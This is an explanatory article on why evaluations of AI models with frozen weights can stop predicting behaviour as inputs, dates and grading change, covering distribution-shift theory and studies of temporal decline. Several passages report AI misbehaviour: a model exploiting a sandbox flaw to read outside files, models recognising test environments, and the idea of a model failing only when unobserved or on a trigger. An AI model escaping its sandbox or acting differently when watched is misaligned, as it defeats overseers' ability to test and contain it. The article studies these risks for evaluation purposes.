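# How a changing world affects AI models whose weights stay fixed

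## What stays fixed and what changes after a model is released

Most AI models in public use stop learning before they are released. The developer trains a model, fixes its weights, tests it and releases it, and people then use it for months or years. During that time, the model stays the same while news breaks, programs get new versions, and new users bring different work. Regulators, businesses and ordinary users all rely on tests from before the release, so it matters how long those tests accurately describe what the model does.

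### Weights, and what freezing them means

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a long calculation that takes text cut into short pieces called tokens and produces a probability for every token that might come next. Software around the model picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The probabilities also depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, at first so that the probabilities fit a huge body of text, and later so that the answers suit the developer's aims. A model is frozen once nobody changes its weights any more.

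A frozen model is a fixed rule that uses its weights θ to assign a probability p_θ(y | x) to each possible output y, given the whole input x. The same input always gives the same probabilities, but the answer can vary. If the model assigns a 90% probability to refusing some request, it will refuse about nine times in ten, both today and a year from now.

Weights are also a file, which a company can copy and keep. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released. In April 2024, users complained that Claude 3 had become worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that "the model file never changes and is immutable once loaded" (reproduced in Willison, 2024). Clinton could see nowhere that drift could occur, since every server was running the same software and the company had not changed the temperature, the setting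 for how much chance affects the choice of tokens.

### The model and the system around it

People use a model as part of a deployed system, which also includes a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), settings, tools, memory of earlier chats and the software that serves the model. Some of these parts change the model's input. For example, a new system prompt, a retrieved web page or a remembered name becomes part of the input x, and the fixed rule then applies to a different x. Other parts determine which model receives a request, or screen the output.

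A system can change while its weights do not. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each model ID refers to the same weights for as long as it exists, but the company may change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic. These updates occasionally cause minor differences in behavior. Anthropic tells customers who notice an unexpected change in a previously stable model that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. This is much more cautious than Clinton's answer in 2024.

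A model's name can also stay in use after the weights behind it change. Since October 8, 2026, Google has automatically sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a customer's program can still request the old model and get the new one. Consecutive versions can perform very differently. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), lists a score of 65.3% for that model on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, against 48.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Google announced the rerouting. When a provider changes the weights or another part of the system without telling users, the change is called a silent update, and users get no notice that the track record they rely on belongs to an earlier version.

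The same mismatch can arise before release. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 in November 2026, early testers complained that it got stuck in unproductive loops and abandoned tasks too soon. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI thought some of these testers had missed last-minute improvements. If so, they reviewed a different version from the one customers received.

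### The argument from fixed weights to stable behavior

If the weights and everything around them don't change, there is a simple case for trusting the model on its record. The same rule that produced its past behavior will produce its future behavior. A model that has answered millions of requests without serious trouble should therefore continue to do so, and a longer record should count for more.

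The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) contrasts models that keep learning after release with models whose weights are frozen. It describes an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, which refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. If CodeBot learns continually, every conversation adjusts its weights. Some users object to its refusals, many of them security professionals with good reasons, and over thousands of conversations the weights come to favor giving in, even though nobody has attacked it. The evaluators' report then no longer describes how CodeBot behaves. A user may also persuade a frozen CodeBot in one conversation, but its weights are the same afterwards. The essay concludes that an evaluation of a frozen model stays valid until the next update, and adds that retrieval and memory also leave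 the weights unchanged.

Freezing a model's weights removes a whole class of causes for worry, but it doesn't by itself keep the overall rate of bad behavior constant. Let P(x) be the share of requests that take the form x, and r(x) the probability that the model behaves badly on x. The overall rate is the sum of P(x) · r(x) over all inputs. If the standard for bad behavior stays the same, freezing the weights keeps r constant, but P depends on the world and can still change.

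Suppose a model fails on 1% of ordinary requests and on 20% of requests of some unusual kind. If the unusual requests make up 1% of traffic, the overall failure rate is 1.19%. If their share grows to 20%, the rate rises to 4.8%, about four times as high, even though the weights haven't changed. If no one had ever sent the unusual requests, the model's record would not have shown the 20% failure rate. Similarly, a CodeBot with fixed weights will abandon its refusals more often overall if more of its users argue with it.

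The missing premise is that future inputs resemble past ones. When they do not, there is a distribution shift, meaning that the mix of cases a model is used on differs from the mix it was trained or tested on. Statisticians also distinguish changes in the inputs from changes in what counts as the right output. The Oxford essay gives an example that contradicts a broad reading of "valid until the next update": a CodeBot trained in January has no knowledge of a software library released in March. The results of a January coding test would still hold for January's tasks.

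Records of good conduct have the same limit. In an assessment of its model Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that monitoring had found no overtly malicious actions, no long-horizon strategic deception and no sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). This finding covers only the requests that came in during the monitoring. An outside partner testing the same model saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

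### What moves

The date is the most predictable change. A model released in September 2026 will be given files, deadlines and news dated 2027, but no records from 2026 contain real requests from 2027. Testers can put a future date in a prompt, but they can't include whatever else will have changed by then.

After a model's training data ends, events continue to happen that the data doesn't cover. For almost every model, these include its own launch. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but its training data ended in April. A model's users can change too, sometimes within a week. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was open only to a limited set of organizations at launch, and OpenAI planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers "in the coming days." The first organizations' experience with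 the model reflected their own requests, which may have differed from those of later users.

Google's changelog for its developer service records changes in both tasks and software. Gemini 3.5 Flash came out on May 19, 2026. Five weeks later, Google added preview support for a tool that lets the model operate a browser, phone or desktop computer, which opened up a kind of work that the first weeks of use gave little evidence about. Google also launched a new programming interface, the Interactions API, on December 11, 2025, and eight days later renamed one of its fields from "total_reasoning_tokens" to "total_thought_tokens." Code that used the old name was no longer correct. The task stayed the same but the right answer changed, so even r(x) in the formula above can change while the weights stay fixed.

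Finally, other AI systems write some of a model's input. Google recommends Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, released in July 2026, as a "subagent," a helper that does parts of a larger job for another AI system. In that role, it gets its instructions from a model rather than a person, so a test made of questions that people wrote may not represent those instructions well.

### Knowledge cutoff, release and use

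A model's knowledge is already out of date on the day it is released. Its knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. This limits its parametric knowledge, meaning what it can state from its weights without looking anything up. Testing and preparation for release add months between the cutoff and the model's first use.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's training cutoff as April 30, 2026, and OpenAI released the model on September 3 that year. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* commits Amazon's cloud division to keeping the model available until at least September 8, 2027. A customer using it that day will be relying on weights whose training data ended more than sixteen months earlier.

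The gap varies a good deal between models. The cutoff for Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), and the cutoff for Gemma 4, whose weights anyone can download, comes from a training summary by Google. The other dates come from two secondary lists, TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* and a table of 20 models in Jozefiak's *How stale is your AI?* (2026).

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Release | Gap at release | Source of the cutoff |
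|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 1, 2026 | 2 to 3 months | Jozefiak |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | 4 months | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026, in some domains January 2025 | September 2, 2026 | 5 to 6 months, in some domains 19 to 20 | Google DeepMind |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | May 18, 2026 | November 17, 2026 | 6 months | TrustList |
| Gemma 4 | January 2025 | April 2, 2026 | 14 to 15 months | Google |

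Anthropic's *Models overview* also lists June 2026 for the models that have since joined or replaced Fable 5.1 in the company's lineup, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

A single cutoff date makes the edge of a model's knowledge look sharper than it is, as the entry for Gemini 3.8 Flash suggests. Anthropic has published two dates per model for this reason. Its *The next generation of Claude Models* gives July 2025 as the end of Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data, but describes the model's knowledge as "most extensive and reliable" only through January 2025. This is probably because people keep writing about an event for years, so the last months before any cutoff are thinly covered. Many developers give no date. Jozefiak found a published cutoff for 10 of the 20 models in September 2026, but this count is probably a little low because it omits the date for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

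Web search helps a model answer a particular question but doesn't change its training cutoff. The retrieved pages become part of the input for that answer, and the next conversation starts from the same weights.

### Three questions inside the word "drift"

People may mean different things when they say a model has drifted. *What is Model Drift?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, defines drift as a decline in performance because real-world data has moved away from the training data. Its example is a fraud detector trained before the pandemic, which might do badly afterwards because people had changed how they shop. The most direct evidence about this loss of accuracy comes from tests on data sorted by date, tests on changed software, and tests that set a model's memory against newer documents.

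A model's conduct is separate from how current its knowledge is, since a model with outdated knowledge can still refuse the requests it should, and a well-informed one can deceive its user. Because its weights are fixed, a model's way of responding to a given input cannot change, but new inputs may bring out behavior that earlier ones did not. The evidence comes mostly from controlled experiments, in which researchers vary the apparent date or some other feature of the context and observe how the model responds, and from studies of models that receive text from other AI systems.

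Whether old test results still predict either of these is a separate question. If accuracy falls exactly as a tester forecast, the test was still a good predictor. An average can also hold steady while failures move from one group of users to another, and the old result then misleads anyone in the second group. The evaluation age is the time between the period a test's data comes from and the period for which someone uses the result. How well the result still predicts depends on that age and on how much the inputs changed in between. Researchers can use theory to work out what a past test guarantees under stated assumptions, then check those assumptions against usage records and monitoring of live services.

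A test can differ from real use even on the day it is run. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.7 Flash can correctly identify when it is in a testing environment, so its test inputs differed recognizably from ordinary ones. Tests also change. Google DeepMind improved its safety evaluations and warned that the new scores were not directly comparable with those in earlier model cards. Checking whether a frozen model's behavior has shifted therefore requires keeping the old test as well as the old weights.

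## Theory: what a past test can guarantee once the inputs change

A test result is an average over the inputs in the test. Applying it to a later period requires an assumption about how the later inputs, and the right answers to them, relate to the earlier ones. Statisticians have worked out what follows from different assumptions, mostly for classifiers, models that sort inputs into fixed categories. Much of this theory also applies to a frozen language model, but usually under a condition that nobody can check in advance.

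### Three ways the data can change

Let x be an input and y the right output for it. The joint distribution p(x, y) is the probability of meeting that pair in use, and it factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

The factor p(x) is the mix of inputs, and p(y | x) is the probability that y is the right output for x. Freezing the weights fixes the model's own probabilities, p_θ(y | x), but not p(y | x).

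In covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. If a translation service gains many users in Brazil, it will get more Portuguese text, but a correct translation of any given sentence is still correct.

In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) is motivated by medical diagnosis, where diseases cause symptoms. An outbreak makes a disease more common but doesn't change the symptoms it causes.

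In concept drift, p(y | x) changes, so the same input can have different correct outputs at different times (*Drift Happens*, 2026). *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a negative word that becomes slang for something positive. A frozen model that sorts reviews into favorable and unfavorable would still treat the word as negative, which would now be wrong.

These definitions assume that each input has a right output, or at least a known spread of them. Many requests to a general-purpose language model, such as a request for a condolence letter, have neither. One way around this is to let x be the request together with the model's answer, and let y be a judge's verdict on that answer. Then p(y | x) gives the share of judges who would accept it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defines a benchmark for language models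 as a distribution over prompts, formats, scoring rules and judges. Real use can differ from the benchmark in any of the four.

A frozen model's score can fall because its graders have changed. If a company replaces its human graders with a stricter automated one, p(y | x) changes for every answer that the new grader rejects and the old ones accepted. This counts as concept drift, even though the users, their requests and the model's answers may be unchanged.

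### How a date changes the kind of shift

At the end of 2025, the right answer to "Who is president of Venezuela?" was Nicolás Maduro. In January 2026 the United States captured Maduro, and Delcy Rodríguez became interim president (Janetsky and Debre, 2026, *Venezuela's new interim president is the daughter of a socialist*). She was still in office that December, when RTVE reported her plan to pardon political prisoners (RTVE, 2026, *Delcy Rodríguez anuncia indultos a presos políticos*).

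If the input is only the question, this is concept drift, because the correct output for the same five words has changed.

If the input includes the date, "It is December 1, 2025. Who is president of Venezuela?" and "It is December 1, 2026. Who is president of Venezuela?" are different inputs, and the right answer to each will never change. But how often people send each one does change. Nobody sent the second in 2025, and hardly anyone sends the first now. This change in frequency, with the right answers fixed, is called covariate shift.

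The events in Caracas are the same in both descriptions, so the kind of shift depends on what the tester counts as part of the input. If the input includes the date, one fixed rule can be right in both periods, which was impossible when the inputs were identical. But the date doesn't supply the missing fact to a model whose training data ended in 2025. Including it also creates a new difficulty for the tester, because requests dated 2026 had zero probability in any record from 2025.

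### A misuse filter when misuse becomes rarer

Label shift can make a filter's alarms much less trustworthy even if the filter is as accurate as before on both harmful and harmless requests. Suppose a filter flags 95% of harmful requests (its sensitivity) and passes 99% of harmless ones (its specificity). The table shows the results for 100,000 requests, first with 1% harmful and then with 0.1%.

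| | 1% harmful | 0.1% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 950 | 95 |
| False alarms | 990 | 999 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 49% | 9% |

The number of harmless requests, which cause the false alarms, has hardly changed, while the number of correct alarms has fallen by nine tenths. The filter's overall accuracy is about 99% in both columns, so a provider that watches only accuracy would not notice the change. The staff who read the alarms would find that more than nine in ten are false.

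If the provider knows the new share of harmful requests, it can correct for this with Bayes' theorem, as *Shift Happens* (2021) explains. Lipton and colleagues showed how to estimate the new share without labeling any new cases. For this filter, if a share π of requests is harmful, the alarm rate a must be

a = 0.95π + 0.01(1 − π), and so π = (a − 0.01) / 0.94

An alarm rate of 1.94% implies a harmful share of 1%, and an alarm rate of 1.094% implies 0.1%. The method works with any classifier whose error rates are known, even an inaccurate one, as long as its outputs carry some information about the category.

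It depends on harmful requests looking the way they used to. Suppose that 1% of requests are still harmful, but their senders have learned to word them differently, and the filter now catches only about 10% of them. The alarm rate is again about 1.094%. The provider would conclude that misuse had fallen by nine tenths, when in fact the filter had become worse at catching it. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states the general problem that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. To find out whether misuse has fallen, someone has to read and label a sample of new requests, including some that raised no alarm.

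### Reweighting an old test

If only the mix of inputs has changed, a tester can reuse old results by counting some of them more heavily. This is importance weighting. Each input gets the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

and the new failure rate is the sum of p_old(x) · w(x) · r(x) over all inputs, where r(x) is again the probability that the model behaves badly on x. Multiplying by the weight cancels p_old(x) and puts p_new(x) in its place.

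The model from the previous section fails on 1% of ordinary requests and 20% of unusual ones. Unusual requests made up 1% of the old test but now make up 20% of all requests. To match the new mix, each unusual test case gets a weight of 20 and each ordinary one a weight of about 0.81. The weighted average failure rate is 4.8%, which is the correct rate for the new mix, and calculating it requires no newly graded answers. The estimate is noisy, though. A test of 1,000 requests would contain about ten unusual ones, and a single extra failure among them would raise the estimate by two percentage points.

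Importance weighting fails for inputs that had zero probability in the old test, because the formula would divide by zero and there are no old results to reweight. Suppose 5% of today's requests are of a kind that the test never included. We can estimate the failure rate on the other 95% from the old results, but the rate on the new kind could be anything from 0% to 100%. The overall rate is therefore uncertain by five percentage points, and a larger version of the same test would not narrow that range.

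The missing condition, which statisticians call overlap, is that every input that can occur in use must have had some chance of occurring in the test. Requiring this of exact prompts is impractical, because long prompts rarely recur word for word, so testers have to compare numerical summaries of prompts instead. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) examines what such summaries leave out. Some omitted variables, such as who wrote the prompt, are outside the text. Others are in the text, where a human reader would notice them, but are lost in the summary. If an omitted variable affects the model's errors and differs between the old data and the new, the reweighted estimate is biased and may be too optimistic. The date missing from the Venezuela question is one such variable.

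Lin and colleagues derived a limit on the size of the bias. The limit depends partly on quantities that a tester can compute, such as the average squared weight, which grows as the overlap gets worse. But it also depends on how strongly the omitted variables are related to the errors and to the weights, which nobody can compute without observing those variables. A tester has to assume plausible values for the strength of these relationships and report the worst case they allow.

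Without overlap between old and new inputs, even the amount of concept drift is undefined. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that if an input never occurred in the old period, the old data do not determine what its right output was then, so the difference between its old and new right outputs can take any value. They instead pair new inputs with old ones, mostly close neighbors, and compare the right outputs within each pair.

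This gives testers a quantity they can estimate and a matching error bound, but they need labeled data from both periods. The bound also assumes that the model's output changes gradually as its input changes. That is a poor assumption for a model with a trigger, a feature of the input, such as a date, that switches the model to different behavior. Such a model might respond in opposite ways to two prompts that differ in one digit of the year, which would make the bound too loose to be useful.

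### A bound on error in new conditions

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, did not assume that right outputs stay the same. They considered a classifier h with two possible outputs, taken from some class H of classifiers, and proved that

error_new(h) ≤ error_old(h) + ½d + λ

plus a term for sampling error.

The first term is the old test result. The second, d, measures how much the new inputs differ from the old ones, based on the outputs of classifiers like h. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some share of the old inputs and some share of the new ones, and d is twice the largest gap between those shares. A tester can estimate d without labels by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier does no better than guessing, d is close to 0. If it separates them perfectly, d is 2, and the bound guarantees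 nothing because it allows an error rate of 100%.

Dated text comes close to this extreme. A classifier that can read dates will perfectly separate requests dated 2026 from those dated 2027, even if they are otherwise identical. The bound then gives no assurance, although the model may do equally well on both.

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error on the old data and error on the new data that any single classifier in H could achieve. A tester can't compute it without the correct outputs for the new inputs, and a tester who had those would have little need for a bound.

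For example, suppose a model answers undated yes-or-no questions such as "Is Nicolás Maduro president of Venezuela?" Between two periods, the right answer flips for 10% of the questions, but the questions themselves stay the same, so d is 0. Any fixed classifier must get each flipped question wrong in one of the two periods, so λ is at least 10%. A model with a 2% error rate in the old period could have a 12% error rate in the new one, and the increase could not be detected from any amount of unlabeled data.

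Ben-David and colleagues expected the right outputs to differ little between domains in practice. This seems reasonable for tasks like identifying parts of speech, one of their examples, because such tasks depend on general properties of language. It is much less reasonable for questions about current officeholders or the latest version of a program.

The sampling term is also a problem for large models because it grows with the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that the class can sort into two groups in every possible way. With a VC dimension of a billion, which is plausible for a network with billions of weights, this term alone would exceed 1 until the tester had collected about a trillion unlabeled inputs. The bound therefore gives no useful number for a modern language model, but it still shows which facts unlabeled inputs can and can't establish.

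Assuming pure covariate shift does not by itself remove the need for new labels. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) considered three assumptions: the old and new inputs are similar, some classifier in the class does well on both, and the right output for each input stays the same, which is the covariate shift assumption. The paper proved that if either of the first two is dropped, the remaining assumptions cannot guarantee successful learning by any method that lacks new labels. It also constructed pairs of tasks that look the same in all the available data, although reweighting the training examples greatly helps in one and does serious damage in the other. These results concern training a new model, but judging a frozen one is difficult for the same reason: the unlabeled data don't show which situation one is in.

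Unfamiliar inputs don't necessarily cause errors, but they often do. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found that natural shifts in users' prompts go together with worse performance.

### How far back to look

Suppose a company grades a few of a model's answers each week and wants to estimate this week's error rate. It has to decide how many earlier weeks to include. This week's sample is small, and adding earlier weeks makes it larger, but some of those older results may reflect conditions that no longer hold.

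*Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) quantifies this tradeoff. If the tester averages the last k periods, the error of the estimate is at most the sum of bias and random noise. The bias is no larger than the biggest difference between today's true rate and the true rate in any of those periods, and the noise shrinks as the sample grows.

In their simplest example, each period supplies one observation and the true rate moves by at most Δ from one period to the next. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the error is then at most

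(k − 1)Δ + 1/√k

The best window is about Δ^(−2/3) periods long and leaves an error of about Δ^(1/3). If Δ is 0.001, the window is about 100 periods and the error is about 0.1. If the world changes eight times as fast, the best window shrinks to about 25 periods and the error doubles. The error grows because faster change makes old data less useful, and there is too little recent data to make up for it.

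The tester doesn't usually know Δ, so Han and colleagues compare the average over each window with the averages over all shorter ones. If the averages over a long window and a short one differ by more than noise can explain, the long window probably includes outdated data. Their method picks the window with the smallest estimated total of bias and noise, and they proved that the result is nearly as good as if the tester had known the best window.

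They tried the method on two real datasets, using windows to choose among competing models. The first dataset held 118,883 machine-learning papers posted between 2020 and 2023, and the task was to estimate what share concerned deep learning. This share drifted slowly, and a fixed window of 64 weeks worked best among those they tried. The second held 211,432 apartment sales in Dubai over 16 years, where prices changed more abruptly and a four-month window worked best. The adaptive method performed nearly as well as the best fixed window on the apartment sales but was further behind on the papers. A rule such as "use the last year of data" would have suited one dataset better than the other, and no one could have known which in advance.

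Freezing a model helps here because results from different weeks all come from the same weights and can be averaged. An unannounced update would mix results from two models. But the method still needs freshly graded answers, and it estimates the current error rate, not next year's.

### Conditions that are rare in testing and common in use

An average over recent weeks can also miss a failure that has hardly occurred yet. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, worked out how badly a tester can misjudge a model in this situation. One example is a self-driving car that was tested in little snow but whose buyer lives where it snows all winter. Another is a language model that was tested on few toxic prompts but has some users who send them most of the time.

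Suppose that some condition holds with probability at most ε in testing and at least δ in use, where δ is larger than ε. There are two models. The safe one behaves the same way whether or not the condition holds. The unsafe one behaves exactly like it until the condition holds, and then its average loss differs by L, on a scale from 0 to 1. A tester runs m independent tests, sees only the outputs, and estimates the risk in use. Srivastava proved that for any method of estimation, the expected error for at least one of the two models is at least

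(δL / 4)(1 − ε)^m

The proof has three steps. First, a single test can distinguish the models only if it meets the condition, which happens with probability at most ε. All m tests therefore miss the condition with probability at least (1 − ε)^m, and when they do, both models give the tester the same results. Second, the models' true risks in use differ by at least δL, so any estimate must be off by at least δL/2 for one of them. Third, a tester who cannot tell the models apart will make this error half the time. The two factors of one half give the 4 in the formula.

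Suppose the condition holds in 1 of 100,000 tests and in 20% of real use. The unsafe model always fails when it holds, and the safe model never does. Their true failure rates in real use are at least 20% and 0%, respectively. After 10,000 tests, there is still about a 90% chance that none has met the condition. The bound is then about 0.045, so the tester's estimate of the failure rate will be off by at least 4.5 percentage points on average for one of the two models.

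A tester needs about ln(1/η) / ε tests to meet the condition at least once with probability 1 − η, where ε is the chance that any one test meets it. For 95% confidence, η is 0.05 and ln(1/η) is about 3, so if ε is 1 in 100,000, that takes about 300,000 tests. If the model misbehaves in only a fifth of the cases where the condition holds, the tester needs five times as many tests, about 1.5 million, to see it misbehave at least once with the same confidence.

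Even 300,000 clean tests would suggest only that failures are rarer than about 1 in 100,000 on the mix of inputs used in testing. They wouldn't limit δ, which depends on what users do. If ε is exactly zero, (1 − ε)^m stays at 1 however large m gets, so more tests of the same kind never help. A model that can reliably recognize tests might put its testers in this position, since it could fail only when it isn't being tested.

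Srivastava also considered testers who choose each test based on earlier answers. In the worst case, this doesn't help them much. If the condition is scattered over the inputs at random, every input the tester picks has the same probability ε of meeting it, and the expected error is at least (εL / 4)(1 − mε). This limit is far weaker because it has the small number ε in place of δ, since a condition scattered at random is, on average, as rare in use as in testing.

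The main bound depends on strong assumptions. The two models must behave identically whenever the condition is absent, so that tests without it reveal no sign of the problem. Real failures often give some warning. A car that will skid in snow may already brake badly in heavy rain, and a tester who noticed that would know to look further. The tester must have no data from actual use and no view of the model's internals. The bound also assumes, in the tester's favor, that a single test meeting the condition is enough to tell the models apart.

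Most importantly, the theorem describes a worst case. It shows that a model could pass many tests and still fail often in use, but not how common such models are. Srivastava notes that typical trained models may not behave this way. Researchers have deliberately trained models to misbehave only under a chosen condition, which shows that such models can exist but not how often ordinary training produces them.

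### Conditions that testers can stage

The figure of 300,000 tests applies to a tester who draws inputs from a fixed mix and waits for the condition to turn up. A tester who suspects a particular condition can often create it. For example, a tester can check whether a model behaves differently in 2028 by stating a 2028 date in the prompt. If half the prompts in a test include that date, ε rises from almost nothing to one half, and there is a 97% chance that at least one of five randomly chosen prompts has it. Finding out how the model's behavior differs takes more tests, but hundreds or thousands may be enough.

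Testers can simulate only the future conditions that somebody has thought of, and the date is just one of the things that will be different in 2028. If a model responds to the stated date, a test that changes the date can reveal it. If it responds to unfamiliar names and events, testers can invent some, but they can't be sure that the model will treat them like real ones. They can't simulate other conditions at all because those depend on information that nobody has yet, such as the factors of a number that nobody has factored.

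## Tests on data sorted by date

Developers usually test a model on a random part of the dataset that they set aside before training. The training and test examples then come from the same years, so the test can't measure any effect of time. To measure that effect, researchers sort the data by date, train a model on text up to a chosen date, and test it on later text.

If the model does worse on the later text, it may be out of date, or the text may be harder. To help tell which, researchers train a second model on text from the later period and give it the same test. If both models do badly, the text is hard, but if only the older one does, its age is the likelier cause.

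Outside researchers can't train a second copy of a finished commercial model on different years, so they can only compare the model's scores on material from different dates. This leaves more possible explanations for any difference in scores.

### News and scientific papers from after training

In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) ran the two-model comparison on two collections of news articles and one of scientific abstracts. For each collection, they trained one model on text up to September 2017 and a control model on the same amount of text, some of it from 2018 and 2019. Both models had 287 million weights and were tested on the same 24,000 documents from 2018 and 2019.

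The test measured perplexity, the exponential of the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model with a perplexity of 20 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better.

The older model's perplexity was 6% higher than the control's on one news collection, 8% higher on the abstracts and 16% higher on the other news collection. On all three, the gap widened over the two years. The size of the gap also depends on how many of the control's training documents came from the test period, which was 35% for the collection with the largest gap and only 6% for the one with the smallest.

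The older model fell behind fastest on proper nouns and numbers, and faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle. Lazaridou and colleagues also identified 287 words that were new or had suddenly become common, such as "Novichok." The older model's perplexity was about 110 on these words, compared with 22 on all words. When one of them first appeared in an article, perplexity was 695. The second time, it was 76 if the first mention was still in the model's input. The weights were the same both times, so the improvement came entirely from the input.

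The same contrast appeared when the models answered questions. Models did much worse at answering from memory who held various government posts in 2019 the earlier their training data ended. But when the questions came with a news article containing the answer, a model trained on text through 2008 did exactly as well on 2009 articles as one trained on text through 2009.

Making the model bigger didn't slow the decline. A version with 60% more parameters predicted text better overall, but its disadvantage grew about as fast as the smaller model's. Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, found a similar pattern in models with billions of parameters. Within a family, larger models scored higher for every year, but their scores still fell toward recent years. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Outdated?*,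 found that larger models worsened faster on Wikipedia text, with a correlation of 0.50 between size and rate of decline. Those models also differed in training data and release date, so size may not be the cause.

### Models trained on a single year

In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) extended the comparison to web text from 2013 to 2025. They used FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC, three collections that developers train language models on. All three come from Common Crawl, an archive that regularly copies part of the web.

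In each collection, documents grew longer over the years and became easier to compress. The mix of subjects and parts of speech moved steadily away from the 2013 mix. Thomas and colleagues also turned the documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compared the yearly averages. Within a single collection, the average moved about as far over the years as the distance between DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC in 2013, so text from the same source but different years can differ as much as text that two teams selected in different ways.

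They then trained a separate model, with 411 million parameters, on each year of each collection and tested it on all the other years. Let L(s, t) be the loss on text from year t of a model trained on year s, where loss is the logarithm of perplexity. The excess loss is

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

Suppose the 2016 model has a loss of 3.2 on text from 2020, and the 2020 model has a loss of 3.1. The excess loss is 0.1, so the 2016 model's perplexity is about 10.5% higher. If 2020 text is unusually hard to predict, both losses go up, and subtracting one from the other removes most of that effect.

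Excess loss was smallest when the training and test text came from neighboring years, and it grew smoothly as the years moved further apart. It was also larger when the test text was newer than the training text than when it was older. This is probably because web pages stay online for years, so a crawl from 2020 contains plenty of text written in 2014, but not the reverse. A model in service always has this larger loss, because the text it processes is newer than its training text.

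In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) found the same asymmetry using larger models (3 billion parameters) and 114 Common Crawl releases from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained models from scratch with data cutoffs about two years apart and compared each with a model trained on the whole period. On months before their cutoffs, the earlier models did about as well as the full one. On later months, their loss was 0.163 higher on average, which is about 18% higher perplexity. That average includes test data from up to eleven years after a model's cutoff.

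The subject also strongly affected how much worse models did on material newer than their training data. Li and colleagues updated another model month by month and tested each monthly version on later material. Compared with the model trained on the whole period, its loss was 0.175 higher on the documentation of PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016, and 0.142 higher on answers from the programming site Stack Overflow. On answers from a mathematics site, the gap was only 0.013, smaller than the gap on older mathematics answers. A test result for mathematics may therefore stay useful much longer than one for PyTorch.

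Some of the change in web text comes from how the pages were crawled. In all three of Thomas and colleagues' collections, the mix of subjects shifted most sharply in 2017, when Common Crawl began adding pages within two links of the million most popular sites. The number of different websites doubled in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in the other two. Li and colleagues found that the share of Wikipedia and news pages fell sharply that year. So a model trained on 2015 text and tested on 2019 text is partly being tested on a different selection of websites. But the crawl can't be the whole explanation, because Lazaridou and colleagues also found a widening gap on scientific abstracts, which didn't come from a web crawl.

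The quality of the training text may also differ between years. Fabre and colleagues took a model trained on text up to 2021 and finished its training on text from 2024 instead of 2021. This raised its score on a set of general tests from 71.7% to 73.2%, although the tests don't cover recent events. Subtracting L(t, t) corrects for difficult text in the test year but not for poor text in the training year, so some of the excess loss of early models may come from worse training data rather than older data.

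Fabre and colleagues' main experiment shows that a model's knowledge can start to decline well before its cutoff. They trained one 6-billion-parameter model on shuffled web text from 2020 to 2024, which is the usual method, and another on text from 2018 to 2025 in date order. Then they asked both about facts that change, such as who coached a basketball team in a given year. The shuffled model did best on 2015 and 2020 and was close to guessing on 2024, even though its training data included 2024. They tested the date-ordered model after each year of data, and it always did best on the year just before its data ended. However, it forgot some older facts as a result.

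Scores can therefore fall on more recent data because of how the developer trained the model, even when that data predates the model's training cutoff.

### Forecasting a model's next score

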